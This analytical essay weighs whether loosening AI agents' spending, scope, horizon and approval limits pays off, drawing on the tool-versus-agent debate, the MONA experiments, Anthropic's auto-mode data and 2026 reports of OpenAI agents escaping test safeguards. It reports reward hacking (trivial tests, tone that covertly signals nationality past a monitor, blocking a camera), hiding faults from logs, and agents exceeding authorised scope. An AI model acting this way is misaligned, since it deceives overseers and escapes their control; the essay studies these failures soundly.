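Premise 1 is that loosening an agent's limits improves the deployer's results. People debated this before anyone sold AI agents, mostly by reasoning about what an unrestricted system could do. Researchers have since measured a good deal, but often by comparing using AI with not using it. Testing Premise 1 requires comparing the same agent under tight and loose limits.

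### An AI that only advises

The tightest scope limit allows a system no actions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for something like this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk. His starting example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

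Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool. A tool and an agent can both start by calculating the action that would most increase some quantity. The tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries it out. He thought that programmers could separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all software, and that a very capable AI in "tool mode" would be "extraordinarily useful" and much safer than an agent.

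Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that users would settle for advice alone, since drivers want to arrive and directions are only a means to that. He argues that a system becomes slower and, eventually, worse when a person must carry out or approve each step, and that a system able to choose actions learns better. He also offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. These arguments support dropping approval gates more strongly than they support widening scope.

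### What a human approver costs

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When one step of a process stays the same, speeding up the other steps helps less and less. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the original time and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision of a high-frequency trading system (*h* = 0.5), so the system can at most double in speed, however fast its software becomes.

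Take a slower process in which each decision needs 5 seconds of computing and 5 seconds of a person's attention:

| Software speed | Time with the person | Time without | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 5.05 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 101 times |

The approver works at the same pace throughout, but a firm gives up more by keeping the approver each time the software improves. It could therefore be right to keep an approval gate with this year's model and have a strong reason to remove that gate two models later.

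This reason to remove a gate is weaker when other steps take most of the time. Suppose a kettle order takes five days to arrive and Alder's buying manager takes two hours to approve it. Removing the gate shortens the process only from 122 hours to 120. A gate also adds little delay on average if it covers few decisions. If the software takes half a second per decision and one decision in a hundred waits 5 seconds for a person, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.55 seconds. Amdahl's law therefore gives Alder a good reason not to have a person approve every price change, but only a weak one to drop the £5,000 rule for orders.

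Gwern argues that people who work with a program eventually introduce more mistakes than they correct. His main case is "advanced chess", in which each player is a human working with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the programs did most of the playing, and people helped by choosing among the suggested moves. Around 2007, by his account, more and more wins came from human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. After that, people mostly prepared openings in advance.

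Barak and Edelman argue against Gwern's general conclusion but give a similar account of chess. They wrote in 2022 that no major advanced chess tournament seemed to have taken place since the release of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and the jump in engine strength that followed. They presume this is because the human on each team would be superfluous.

So the gate did become a handicap in chess, though only after some years in which the human made the team stronger. But the programs won without gaining a wider scope, since they could still make only legal moves in a single game. Chess is also unusually well suited to removing the human because the result of the game captures everything that matters. A chess program can't win by cheating a supplier or leaking customers' data, so the approver has only the result to protect. When Alder's manager rejects an order because the supplier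 looks fraudulent, the manager may be using information that the agent doesn't have.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's technical argument is that systems learn more from data they choose than from data they are given. Suppose Alder sells a kettle at one of 1,024 possible prices, and customers buy it at every price up to some unknown limit. Finding the exact limit from sales at random prices would take on the order of a thousand observations. An agent that chooses each price based on the last result needs ten, because each test halves the remaining range. Real customers are less consistent, but choosing the data still helps, and Gwern gives many examples of this from statistics and machine learning.

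Most of these examples concern actions inside the computer, such as which parts of an input to process, how long to compute and which examples to train on. A system can do all of this without access to a bank account. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, with no money at stake. Such results are a reason to train and run AI in an agent-like way, but they give Alder no reason to raise a spending cap.

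The exception is tasks where the agent has to act in the world to get the information it needs. For these, scope does affect how well the agent learns. Alder's agent can't find out what customers will pay without changing real prices. Under its limit of 10% a day, it would need eight days to test a doubled price, while an agent without the limit could do so in an hour.

### The proof that an agent can't do worse

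Gwern's proof relies on tools being a special case of agents. An agent can act as a tool by only communicating, so it does as well as the tool where acting doesn't help and better where it does. More generally, the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any of its subsets. The same reasoning would show that no scope limit can ever improve an agent's results.

He attaches two demanding conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn when not to act, and a horizon long enough to make up for what it loses while exploring.

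Suppose Alder's agent can leave things as they are, which is worth £0, and a wider scope adds options that would each lose £100. The agent doesn't know these values, so it estimates each new option's value with a random error whose standard deviation is £100, then takes whichever option looks best. With one bad option available, it chooses that option about 16% of the time and loses £16 on average. With ten, at least one usually looks profitable by chance, so it chooses a bad option about 82% of the time and loses £82 on average. The proof holds for an agent that knows the value of its options, but this agent can only estimate them, so each added bad option increases its average loss.

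Experience can fix the problem. If the agent tries each of the ten options nine times and averages the results, its error falls to about £33, and the chance that it goes on to choose a bad option falls to about 1%. But the ninety trials cost £9,000. If one option instead earns £100 each time and the other nine lose £100, the trials lose £7,200 overall, and the agent needs 72 days of using the good option once a day to recover the money. An agent that maximises this month's profit would do better never to explore. A wider scope may therefore be profitable only if the deployer also lengthens the horizon.

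This weakens the proof but doesn't refute the argument. Agents' estimates improve, and a deployer can buy an agent that has already learned from other firms' mistakes. If one of the ten options is worth £10,000, the trials cost little by comparison. But the benefit of loosening does depend on how well a particular agent judges its own options. Even Gwern expects law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure will always be there. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on his essay's reading list, argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

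### The case that short horizons are enough

Barak and Edelman argue for horizon limits in particular. They accept that AI will surpass people in fields such as software engineering, marketing and hacking, and even that someone may build an AI that can carry out plans over years. But they question what they call Hypothesis 2, that AIs with long-term goals would completely dominate those without them. If the hypothesis were true, a firm that used only short-term AI would be at a severe competitive disadvantage.

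Barak and Edelman's short-term AI, which can drive cars and execute trades, is much broader than Karnofsky's tool. They count a goal as short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits soon after the work is done, as with a piece of software or the design of a bridge. Running a company for a decade is a long-term goal because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Their argument therefore offers little support for scope limits, since a firm could accept it and still give its agents wide powers.

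Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both firms have excellent AI for writing code, designing products and buying supplies, so the all-AI firm can win only if AI is also much better than a human at setting strategy. They doubt that it would be, because the advantage of superior information processing shrinks as the time horizon grows.

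Their analogy is weather forecasting, where a sophisticated method is much more accurate than a simple one a few days ahead but only slightly more accurate much further ahead. The same can happen with a shop's sales. Suppose 90% of any gap between Alder's sales and their normal level carries over to the next week, and a random shock is added. The best possible forecast then explains 81% of the variation in sales one week ahead, 43% four weeks ahead and about 6% a quarter ahead. Always predicting normal sales explains none of it, so the most that skill can add falls from 81 percentage points to about 6.

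Critics of the essay answered that wealth and technology don't return to normal in this way. A firm that grows 1% a week faster than its rival is 68% larger after a year, and the advantage keeps growing. The objection is fair, but the firm could gain its 1% by making good short-term decisions each week. Long-horizon skill is necessary only when a firm must take losses before it profits, as when it builds a warehouse that pays off in three years. Even then, a human executive might decide to build the warehouse and leave the rest to short-term agents.

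Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance exams, in which chief executives score lower than some professionals whose work is shorter-range. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found this the weakest part of their essay. Executives may owe much of their performance to experience and to abilities that the tests measure poorly, and firms don't always choose the best candidate. High executive pay might even suggest that ability matters a great deal in the job.

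Their last main argument is that even if long-term AI is powerful, engineers may be able to extract short-term modules from it that are just as useful. They point to Stockfish, a chess engine that took some ideas from AlphaZero and later beat engines of AlphaZero's type. Christiano replied that nobody has a clear method for extracting short-term modules from a model that pursues long-term goals, and that Stockfish isn't a convincing example. Its engineers do seem to have copied an idea from AlphaZero more than extracted a module from it.

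### Why developers might lengthen the horizon anyway

Christiano agreed that AI will probably have its greatest advantage in short-term, well-scoped work, and that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could postpone the most serious risks. He disagreed about why developers would train AI for longer horizons. He thought they might do so to fix flaws in short-term training, even if they didn't want a long-term planner.

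In his example, a company trains an AI to write code. The company can judge the code by reading it and the AI's explanation, or by running it and seeing what users report in the first hour. Judging by results usually works better, and the advantage grows as the code becomes harder for people to assess. But it also rewards code that only makes the first hour look good, for instance by hiding faults from the logs or suppressing complaints. If the company discovers the trick a month later, it may be tempted to mark that code as bad and train on the correction. The AI's rewards then depend on what happens over a month, so it may learn to stop hiding faults, or to hide only those that nobody will find within a month. If the company does this each time it catches a trick, the time horizon keeps growing.

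This matters for premise 1 because it gives firms a commercial reason to lengthen horizons even if Barak and Edelman are right about strategy. Christiano loosely guessed that there was a 40% chance of tampering becoming a significant problem if developers kept building AI roughly as they did in 2022. One objection is that tampering hurts the company that uses the AI, much as a dishonest employee would, so the company has reason to look for a real remedy. Whether it finds one may depend on how much quality it loses by judging code by reading it instead of by its results. If the loss is small, a cautious firm can accept it, but if it is large, firms that judge by results will have better products to sell, at least until a concealed fault comes to light.

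In 2023 Barak said he did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits as agents. He argued that most of an AI's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, which needs no actions. He said developers had spent 99.9% of the computing for models like GPT-3.5 on this predictor, and that a light layer on top turns it into a chatbot or a stock trader. Developers now put far more computing into reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, so the 99.9% figure is out of date. Even if most of the intelligence comes from prediction, a deployer that wants the benefits of the layer on top still has a reason to add it.

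### What a short training horizon costs

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, ran experiments that bear directly on Christiano's worry. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's action at step *i* to increase the sum of present and future rewards,

*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

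where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA sets *γ* to zero, which leaves only the reward for the present step. It then adds an approval score, an overseer's judgement of how much the step seems to help with what comes later. To train a purchasing agent this way, Alder's developer would ask an experienced buyer to rate each order when the agent places it, and would not use the profit that the order made three months on.

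*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* traces the idea behind MONA, which predates the name, back through Karnofsky, who was looking for ways to get useful work from AI safely, to Christiano. Although MONA uses a short training horizon, an agent trained with it can have a long goal horizon. It can take steps whose benefits come much later, provided the overseer could see their value in advance.

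Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both methods. Two of them used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model on tasks with two steps:

- In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software, which it had to get past those tests. The reward for the tests covered whether they were valid and correct but not whether they were thorough.
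- In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. By design, the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary training, the programming model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its measured score rose while its software did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and better on the thorough ones. In the loan task, the ordinary model learned to describe the same finances in a worrying tone for applicants of one nationality and a reassuring tone for others, which conveyed their nationality without the monitor catching it. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed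 only the applicant's nationality. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

Barak and Edelman had used almost the same programming example to argue that a model trained on each task separately would not sabotage its own tests to make later tasks easier. The experiment supports this claim. It also supports Christiano, because the sabotage appeared once training added the rewards of the two steps together.

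A short horizon can be a competitive advantage or a handicap, depending on whether buyers notice the faults it prevents. In the programming task, the short horizon gave a better product, and a firm using it would lose out only if customers judged software by the developer's own tests. In the loan task, it gave a lower score on the outcome a lender cares about. A lender that looked only at repayments would prefer the model that broke the rule, and the harm would fall on the applicants.

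The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. With a short horizon, the agent pushed in one box, as the researchers intended. With a long one, it first blocked the camera with a box and then collected the reward twice. When the researchers made the approval score less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, though, there was still some horizon at which it did the task well without cheating.

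MONA also depends on where the approval score comes from. In the loan task, another AI model scored the rewritten application. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the score on results. They let a frozen model, which training no longer changed, finish the task and used the outcome of its loan decision as the approval score. The cheating came back, because the model in training learned to write its summary in a tone that influenced the frozen model. Developers therefore can't simply replace the overseer with measured results, because approval has to rest on whether a step looks sensible beforehand.

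Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, almost by definition, MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training. It also rules out good strategies that people can't understand, such as AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol that first looked like a blunder but proved brilliant. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because the risks it addresses were still limited. MONA also doesn't stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing software that contains the expected answers to the tests. Results from two-step tasks on a small model are weak evidence of how much a developer would lose by training a commercial agent this way for jobs with hundreds of steps.

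*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also acknowledges that myopic training reduces performance, although it needn't hinder work within the shorter horizon. The forum post that accompanied *MONA* says that using an agent that doesn't plan would be an easier way to prevent planned cheating, but that such an agent might be "safe but overtly useless".

### Long tasks from short training

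Another reason Barak and Edelman expected short training horizons is that reinforcement learning gets harder as the horizon grows. An agent that is rewarded only at the end of a long task will rarely earn the reward. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes a ten-step task about 35% of the time and a fifty-step task about 0.5% of the time. Nearly all its attempts at the longer task therefore earn no reward, which leaves little signal to train on.

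*Bootstrapping LLMs to Reason over Longer Horizons via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simplified mathematical model to confirm the problem that Barak and Edelman identified and to show a way round it. In this model, training that begins with short tasks and gradually lengthens them needs exponentially fewer examples than training directly on the full length. Rewarding every step separately has an equivalent effect. So the problem isn't a permanent barrier to training on long tasks.

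Rewarding each step brings back the problem of gaming. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a model to score each step of an agent's work, then trained the agent on those scores. The step scores kept rising, but the agent's actual success rate peaked and then fell. Combining several scoring models didn't help, because all their scores kept rising too. A developer who saw this would be tempted to check the scores against the final outcome, which lengthens the training horizon again, much as Christiano described.

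### How long a task an agent can finish

Deployers usually buy agents that someone else has trained, and have to decide how much work to give them at once. METR's time horizons bear on that decision. The usual figure is for a 50% success rate, but METR also publishes one for 80%. In its original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon was nearly five hours at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of a newer model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. It regards figures above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

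Few deployers would give important work to an agent that fails half the time, so the 80% figure is closer to what they need, and many need a higher success rate. METR fits a smooth curve to success rates at different task lengths. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two published points on that curve imply a success rate of about 71% on tasks that take a person an hour. Extending the curve to 95% success gives tasks of about two minutes, but this estimate may be inaccurate because it is far from the two points.

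How the deployer handles failures depends on what they cost. Suppose a person can check a finished task for £15 and catches every failure. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and an uncaught failure costs *L*, checking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*L* is more than £15. At 50% reliability, Alder should check any task whose failure would cost more than £30. At 80% the threshold is £75, and at 99% it is £1,500. Higher reliability therefore does more than longer tasks to make approval gates uneconomic, and a model with a long 50% horizon may still need a person to check nearly everything that matters.

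METR compares different models and doesn't run the same model under different limits. Its time horizons therefore show what looser limits might make possible, but they don't measure how much a deployer gains from loosening its limits. Agents usually work faster than people, so Alder might lose nothing from a one-hour limit on each run, even on a task that takes a person four hours.

### Whole economies and whole firms

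*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives numerical estimates for a question similar to the one Karnofsky and Gwern dispute. In Sytsma's "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In his "Agent World", AI can do their jobs at least as well as they can, and firms can copy it as often as they like. He simulates economic growth from 2025 to 2045 many times, varying his assumptions about quantities such as investment in computing. Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median comparison.

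The result partly follows from the set-up, as Sytsma says. The size of the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition, and Agent World removes that limit. He also assumes that Agent World's AI is safe and that the transition has no major costs. Even so, Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the runs, where agents are inefficient and computing is scarce.

A few extreme runs strongly affect the averages. Sytsma gives the size of Agent World's economy in 2045 as three, 3.6 and nearly four times that of Tool World. A steady lead of 3.8 percentage points in annual growth would make it only about 2.1 times as large after twenty years, and a lead of 2.6 points about 1.7 times. The reported ratios are higher because in some runs growth explodes and Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger.

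The greater difficulty for premise 1 is that the two worlds differ in what AI can do as well as in what people permit it to do. Neither world describes an economy full of highly capable agents working under spending caps and approval gates. Sytsma finds that Agent World's lead reaches 25 points or more by 2045 where AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce, while partial use brings much smaller gains. That suggests large gains from removing people from research altogether, but it is little evidence on whether Alder should raise its agent's weekly budget.

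Evidence from firms is less dramatic. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. These figures don't isolate the effect of loosening an agent's limits. The gap between coding and releases looks like an example of Amdahl's law. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been only about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by no more than 56% unless firms also sped up other steps, such as testing, review and deciding what to build. A firm could take this as a reason to remove human review, but if weak demand is limiting downloads, more releases won't help.

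McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This survey, too, measures adoption and not how tightly companies limit their agents. That share could have stayed flat because agents brought little benefit, or because they brought real savings that competition passed on to customers, as in the duopoly where both owners chose aggressive mandates and both earned less. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the limits on the same agent across comparable firms and recording each firm's gains along with its rivals' losses.

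## What deployers did with agent limits in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 some deployers loosened their agents' limits and others tightened them. These changes are evidence about premise 2, that some rival will loosen, and premise 3, that the market rewards that rival fast enough to matter. The clearest loosening happened in coding agents, which edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer, but it is much less clear that competition caused it.

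### Approval requests that nobody reads

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before each action by default. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in "auto mode" from the 14th. In this mode a classifier, a second AI system, checks each action in the user's place and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Large companies had to opt in at first, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

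Anthropic said it made the change mainly because users had stopped reading the requests and because auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption. The first problem, approval fatigue, develops gradually. Suppose Alder's agent asks the buying manager to approve 200 small actions a day, and one request in a thousand is dangerous. A dangerous request arrives about once a working week, and a manager who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. At 20 seconds a request, the manager spends more than an hour a day on approvals that almost never change anything. The manager starts to skim, then writes a rule that lets common actions through, then turns the requests off.

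In Anthropic's data, users approved 97% of permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve commands automatically, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they did pay attention to some requests.

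To find out how much protection the requests gave, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases where the two disagreed give the full breakdown:

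| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Having a tester check every command after the classifier would have caught only six more dangerous ones, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. If Alder's manager did as well as the average tester, Alder would pay for about 41 hours of approval work per dangerous request caught. Even a company with no competitors would want to replace that approval step.

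The testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier let through 11%. On these numbers, the old approval gate was strict in principle but weak in practice, and replacing it with the classifier may even have tightened the effective limit on each command. Longer runs work in the opposite direction because the agent issues more commands. If dangerous commands make up a constant share of the total, an agent in auto mode would carry out as many of them as an agent with a human approver once it ran about eight times as many commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

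The testers in the experiment worked in an environment built for the study, where approving a bad command did them no harm. Programmers whose own databases were at risk might read commands more carefully. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product.

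### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how much freedom users gave agents before the default changed. It measured the length of each "turn" in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

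This rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic took that as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements had contributed, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. It called this gap a "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar argument. All three companies sell AI, so they gain if customers agree. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggested this was because new users had joined and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

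New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users may come to trust the tool with experience, but heavy users may also have been readier to drop approvals from the start. Anthropic's study included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

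Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concluded that they still oversaw the agent but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder gave the increase less weight. Its reading seems more accurate for long, unattended work, because people can interrupt only what they are watching. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, which use its models through an API, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

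### Tired users, rivals and a shared supplier

Approval fatigue can weaken limits on agents even without competition. Users wrote their own exemptions because the approval requests annoyed them. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly to keep some limit in place, because tired engineers were switching off the checks altogether.

Competition can still lead companies to loosen defaults that irritate users. A programmer tired of one agent's requests for approval can quickly try another company's agent, so the first company has reason to remove the irritation before it loses the customer. By July 2026 OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had its own mode, called Auto-review, in which software reviewed actions. OpenAI released a new version about a week before Anthropic announced its change. The timing is consistent with imitation, but also with the two companies responding separately to the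 same complaint.

Anthropic and OpenAI were competing partly on safety. Anthropic hired a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack both companies' products by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read. None of the 720 attempts worked against any of Anthropic's three models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. Anthropic published the comparison in the announcement of its new default. A company can therefore advertise a looser approval rule and a tighter classifier together, a possibility that the simple version of the argument that competition wears away limits leaves out.

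There is little sign that the older, stricter default had hurt Claude Code in the market. Anthropic says the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, when the agent still asked for approval by default. This isn't strong evidence against premise 3, since users who disliked the requests could turn them off. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on business plans completed about 25% more code submissions. But those users had chosen the mode, so it may not explain the difference, and more submissions don't show that their firms took business from competitors.

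Looser defaults also matter because they apply to every deployer who has never touched the setting. Suppose Alder and Birch rent the same agent, and the developer removes the approval step for both on the same morning. Neither shop has decided anything or gained an advantage over the other. Premise 2 then holds among developers, even if no deployer is reckless. A developer could tighten limits just as fast by restoring the approval step for everyone in another update.

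### Short runs that add up

Limits on run length can weaken even if every run stays short. Birch's hourly agent, for example, used notes to pass its plan from one run to the next. If a timer starts each new run, the job has no end date.

Anthropic's figures on turn length can't show this because they treat each turn separately. Its data on other companies' agents are even less informative here, since Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into one job. One hint in those data is that the activities Anthropic rated most autonomous included system checks during "heartbeat checks", a name that suggests a timer wakes the agent at regular intervals. These scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk.

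Convenience seems enough to explain long-running monitoring agents, since a monitor that forgets everything each hour can't notice that a fault has been getting worse for days. Rivals matter more when the value of the work depends on how it compares with theirs. Anthropic's list includes one such job, automated cryptocurrency trading for profit, which scored 7.7 for autonomy, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, is a clearer case of long unattended work. It runs research agents overnight to try to improve measured results, and its engineers review the work in the morning. No published figure shows whether Nuro's competitors do the same or whether Nuro would stop if they stopped.

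### Agents with access to mail and money

Personal agents take these habits outside software. Companies now advertise agents that read a person's mail, book travel, make purchases and look through private records. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) based an experiment on these abilities, in which each participant supervised one agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required eleven of them. In the other seven, the agent went too far, for instance by calling the airport unasked or reading the participant's bank activity to help with a trip budget.

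The experimenters sorted the 18 actions by whether they spent money, sent or published information, deleted something or opened private information. Five fit none of these categories and ran automatically. Any approval gate built from categories lets through whatever the categories leave out. Adding categories closes gaps but produces more approval requests, and so more approval fatigue.

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. Most of its published evidence for the mode came from coding. Anthropic noted in its autonomy study that software is unusually easy to supervise, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing the work. A sent email is also harder to take back than an edit to a file. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, though,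 only 0.8% of actions on its programming interface appeared irreversible.

The companies on the other side of a transaction can limit personal agents too. US banks had been blocking outside agents from operating in customers' accounts and making payments, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. Neither the company that sells a personal agent nor its customer can remove that limit by changing the agent's settings. Competition could still wear the limit away, but it would have to be competition among banks rather than among companies that sell agents. Banks might give way if enough customers moved to one that admitted agents.

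### Most deployed agents stay on short runs

Coding agents are not typical of deployed agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of the builders of 86 agents in use or in pilot projects, conducted between April and November 2025. The systems covered 26 fields, including banking, technology and corporate services. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent took ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene, and 47% said fewer than five. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on the 68% figure would be about 12 percentage points.

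Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical need, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment with automatic checks. The teams said they deliberately gave up capability in exchange for control. Research prototypes take many more steps than deployed agents, and the limits tighten when an agent goes into service.

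Most of these teams had little reason to remove the human for the sake of speed. Two-thirds of the survey respondents accepted response times of minutes or longer, and the interviewed teams said that agents taking minutes were still ten times as fast as people. The argument from Amdahl's law, that a human approver becomes the bottleneck as software gets faster, is therefore weak here. It applies better to the five interviewed teams whose agents had to respond in real time, such as those running voice agents.

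These deployers limited how long their agents ran because the agents made mistakes that would have harmed the deployers themselves, not out of concern for outsiders. Asked for their top priority in development, 38% of survey respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, and 3% chose governance. If better models make fewer mistakes, deployers will have less reason to keep the limits and could drop them without any pressure from competitors. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle. Their survey was done only once, with models that companies have since replaced, so it can't settle the question.

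Its sample also leans towards the researchers' own networks and towards agents that had survived long enough to reach users. The second bias matters for premise 3, because if loosely bounded agents had won customers quickly in these fields, the survivors would probably have included more of them by late 2025. Instead, successful deployers had mostly kept their agents tightly limited. The survey could still have missed a trend that was only beginning.

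### Tightening after July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents escaped the safeguards around a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident changed what many deployers wanted from their agents. By late August, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) was advising companies on how to limit their agents' autonomy, though such advice is only weak evidence that managers changed anything. In September, Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported that fear of rogue agents was prompting firms to impose such limits.

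Banking is the best-documented case. In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that US banks were restricting their own internal agents. According to the Hindustan Times, banks were limiting how long agents could keep working, which is a horizon limit, and keeping passwords and activity records out of their reach. They were also separating agents from critical systems and planning how to carry on if they had to shut one down. No bank had itself had a model escape its safeguards. The evidence comes from unnamed sources, only one of whom described the limits on working time. Some of the access controls already existed, and the banks tested or extended them.

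Banks compete hard with one another, so their reaction counts against a simple version of premise 2 in which competition always pushes towards looser limits. A change in belief can easily explain the reaction. In the earlier example, a firm gained $2 million a year by loosening its limits and would lose $50 million in a failure. That firm loosens if it thinks the yearly chance of failure is 1%, but not if it thinks the chance is above 4%. An accident at another company can raise its estimate above 4% even if its own agents haven't changed.

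By the same reasoning, the tightening could fade. If several years pass without an accident, the estimates may drift down again, while the cost of the limits will still appear in every budget. The reports cover only the first few months after the breach. Firms also didn't all react alike. Anthropic made auto mode its default within weeks of the breach and extended it in October, while the banks were tightening their limits.

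A market for tools that enforce limits on agents has also appeared. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* described an NVIDIA product that monitors agents from outside and stops them when they exceed their permitted boundaries. If such controls become cheap and reliable, a deployer could keep its scope limits while removing the approvals that slow it down. Firms would then have less to gain from loosening limits to compete.

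### OpenAI's pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI also held back as a developer. ITWeb reported that it paused some work on its Astra model after tests indicated that the model could reach a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

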